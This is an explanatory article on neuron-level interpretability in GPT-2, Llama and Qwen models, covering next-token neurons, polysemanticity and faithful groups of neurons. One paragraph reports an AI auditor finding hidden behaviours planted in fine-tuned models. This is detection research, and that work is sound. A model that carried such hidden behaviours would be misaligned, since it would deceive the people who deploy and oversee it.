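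The same approach worked less well for a neuron in layer 28 that seemed to predict " though". Its activation was only loosely related to that prediction because the neuron also promotes " however", so counting only " though" had made many correct cases look like errors. An output vector can therefore also have a theme, and looking only at the top token can hide it.

### The attention heads behind a next-token neuron

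In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) call neurons like this "next-token neurons" and investigate what activates them. From each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they took the 40 neurons whose output vectors had the highest dot product with any token. For each neuron, they found the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most.

They then measured how much each attention head contributed to the activation by taking the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average. GPT-4 described how the prompts on which a head was active differed from those on which it was not. The table shows some of the results, including those for two smaller GPT-2 models.

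| Model | Layer and neuron | Token raised | Context in which one head activates the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10, 1453 | "then" | "if" statements in shell scripts |
| GPT-2 small | 11, 822 | "time" | "this time", for a repeated event |
| GPT-2 medium | 23, 2257 | "some" | "for quite some time" |
| GPT-2 Large | 31, 364 | "number" | "peaked at number one" |
| GPT-2 Large | 31, 364 | "number" | "mobile number", "passport number" |

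The last two rows show the same neuron with two different heads, and in both cases it makes the same word more likely. A reader who saw only its top tokens could easily call it polysemantic, since they would include "at" from articles about music charts and "passport" from official forms.

Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 use its description of each head to predict whether the head would be active on ten new prompts. The mean score was 0.575, only slightly better than the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. Each head was active on five of the prompts and inactive on the other five. Guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so across many heads some high scores will be luck. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that were active whenever a phrase was repeated.

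Ablating the heads gave better evidence. When the researchers set a head's output to zero, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on the others. The difference was statistically significant in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large. The drops were small relative to the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads have the same effect. Ablating a head also removes its other effects on the output, so the experiment doesn't prove that the drop came through the neuron. Holding the neuron's activation fixed while ablating the head would separate the effect through the neuron from the rest.

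### Mixed inputs with a single output

The Llama neuron that adds "John" is an even clearer case than the "number" neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that it adds the name whether the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have almost nothing in common except the answer. The description that Choi and colleagues' automated method produced from the neuron's activations doesn't mention John.

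A neuron's output vector is fixed, but it could still combine several unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

A mixed list of top tokens shows that a neuron responds to different inputs, but it may be useful for the model to treat those inputs alike, for example because the same word should follow them. We should therefore check whether the neuron's output vector is also mixed before calling the neuron polysemantic. In GPT-2, the quickest check is to compare the tokens that follow each example with the tokens that the output vector makes more likely.

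The 1% figure counts contributions in sampled cases, not neurons with two roles, and it covers only concepts added at the same time. A gated neuron can add its output vector on one occasion and subtract it on another, and the two directions may have different meanings. A single concept in the output vector also doesn't guarantee a single effect, since later layers might use the same vector differently in different contexts.

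Tigges and colleagues looked at this last possibility in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped cases with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or a dominant one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were still polysemantic by this standard. The method counts two unrelated texts as one mode if the neuron does the same thing in both, so it tends to find fewer roles than someone reading top examples would.

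### Using neurons to detect harmful text

A neuron with a clear effect on the output can still be a poor detector. If we used the "John" neuron to find text about hacking, it would also activate on passages about the Bible. For detection, the texts that activate a neuron matter more than what it adds to the output.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors in models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using each neuron's top passages, its automated description and the tokens that the J-lens linked to its output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

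This is fairly good evidence that the readings are useful, because a misleading description would have led to a poor choice of neuron. But the selection used evidence about both inputs and outputs, so we can't tell how well a list of activating passages would have worked alone. A trained classifier is still usually the better choice when there are enough labelled examples.

The neurons also helped with a harder task, finding hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. According to 新智元, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 such models three times each. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, and in 61% when it could also push the model along the direction that fine-tuning had changed most. Adding information about neurons raised the rate by another 14 percentage points, to 75%.

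### Small groups of neurons

Most predictions depend on more than one neuron. Shone and Dunlap also tried to make a model forget single facts by removing neurons, and 新智元 reports that they had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges, another Latin American writer.

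Arora and colleagues offer a more systematic way to find such groups. They tested it mainly on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with sentences such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and its verb. For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs to select neurons and 40 new pairs to test them.

They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the logits of the singular and plural verb. The estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the gap. They calculated this gradient after replacing the model's nonlinear functions with linear approximations. Choosing neurons by their descriptions is a different method, which Huang and colleagues had found to be little better than choosing at random in GPT-2 XL.

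The test itself used the unmodified model. With everything outside the selected group set to its average, they measured how much of the original gap remained:

faithfulness = (gap with only the group − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. They then did the reverse, setting the selected group to its average and leaving the other neurons alone. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model and 0 with nothing. If the group alone produces a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the other neurons produce a gap of 0.4 without it, the second score is 0.1. An ideal group would score 1 and 0, meaning that it is sufficient and the model has no substitute for it.

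About 200 neurons came close to this ideal. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP block's output instead of its neurons, they needed groups about 100 times larger, which is direct evidence that the distinction between the two kinds of "neuron" matters in practice. But the new sentences followed the same templates as the ones used to select the neurons, so the same 200 might not be enough for agreement in ordinary prose.

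In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Changing any group except the one for "state" altered the top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. But the researchers chose a multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, so some activations may have been far from their normal values.

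They also changed one neuron at a time, multiplying its activation by a number in a narrower range, from 0 to 2. For a neuron in layer 23 with the automated description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", this could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions. Here the description based on activations was a good guide to the neuron's function, but it didn't show that the neuron could change the answer by itself, which few of the other neurons in its group of 257 are likely to do.
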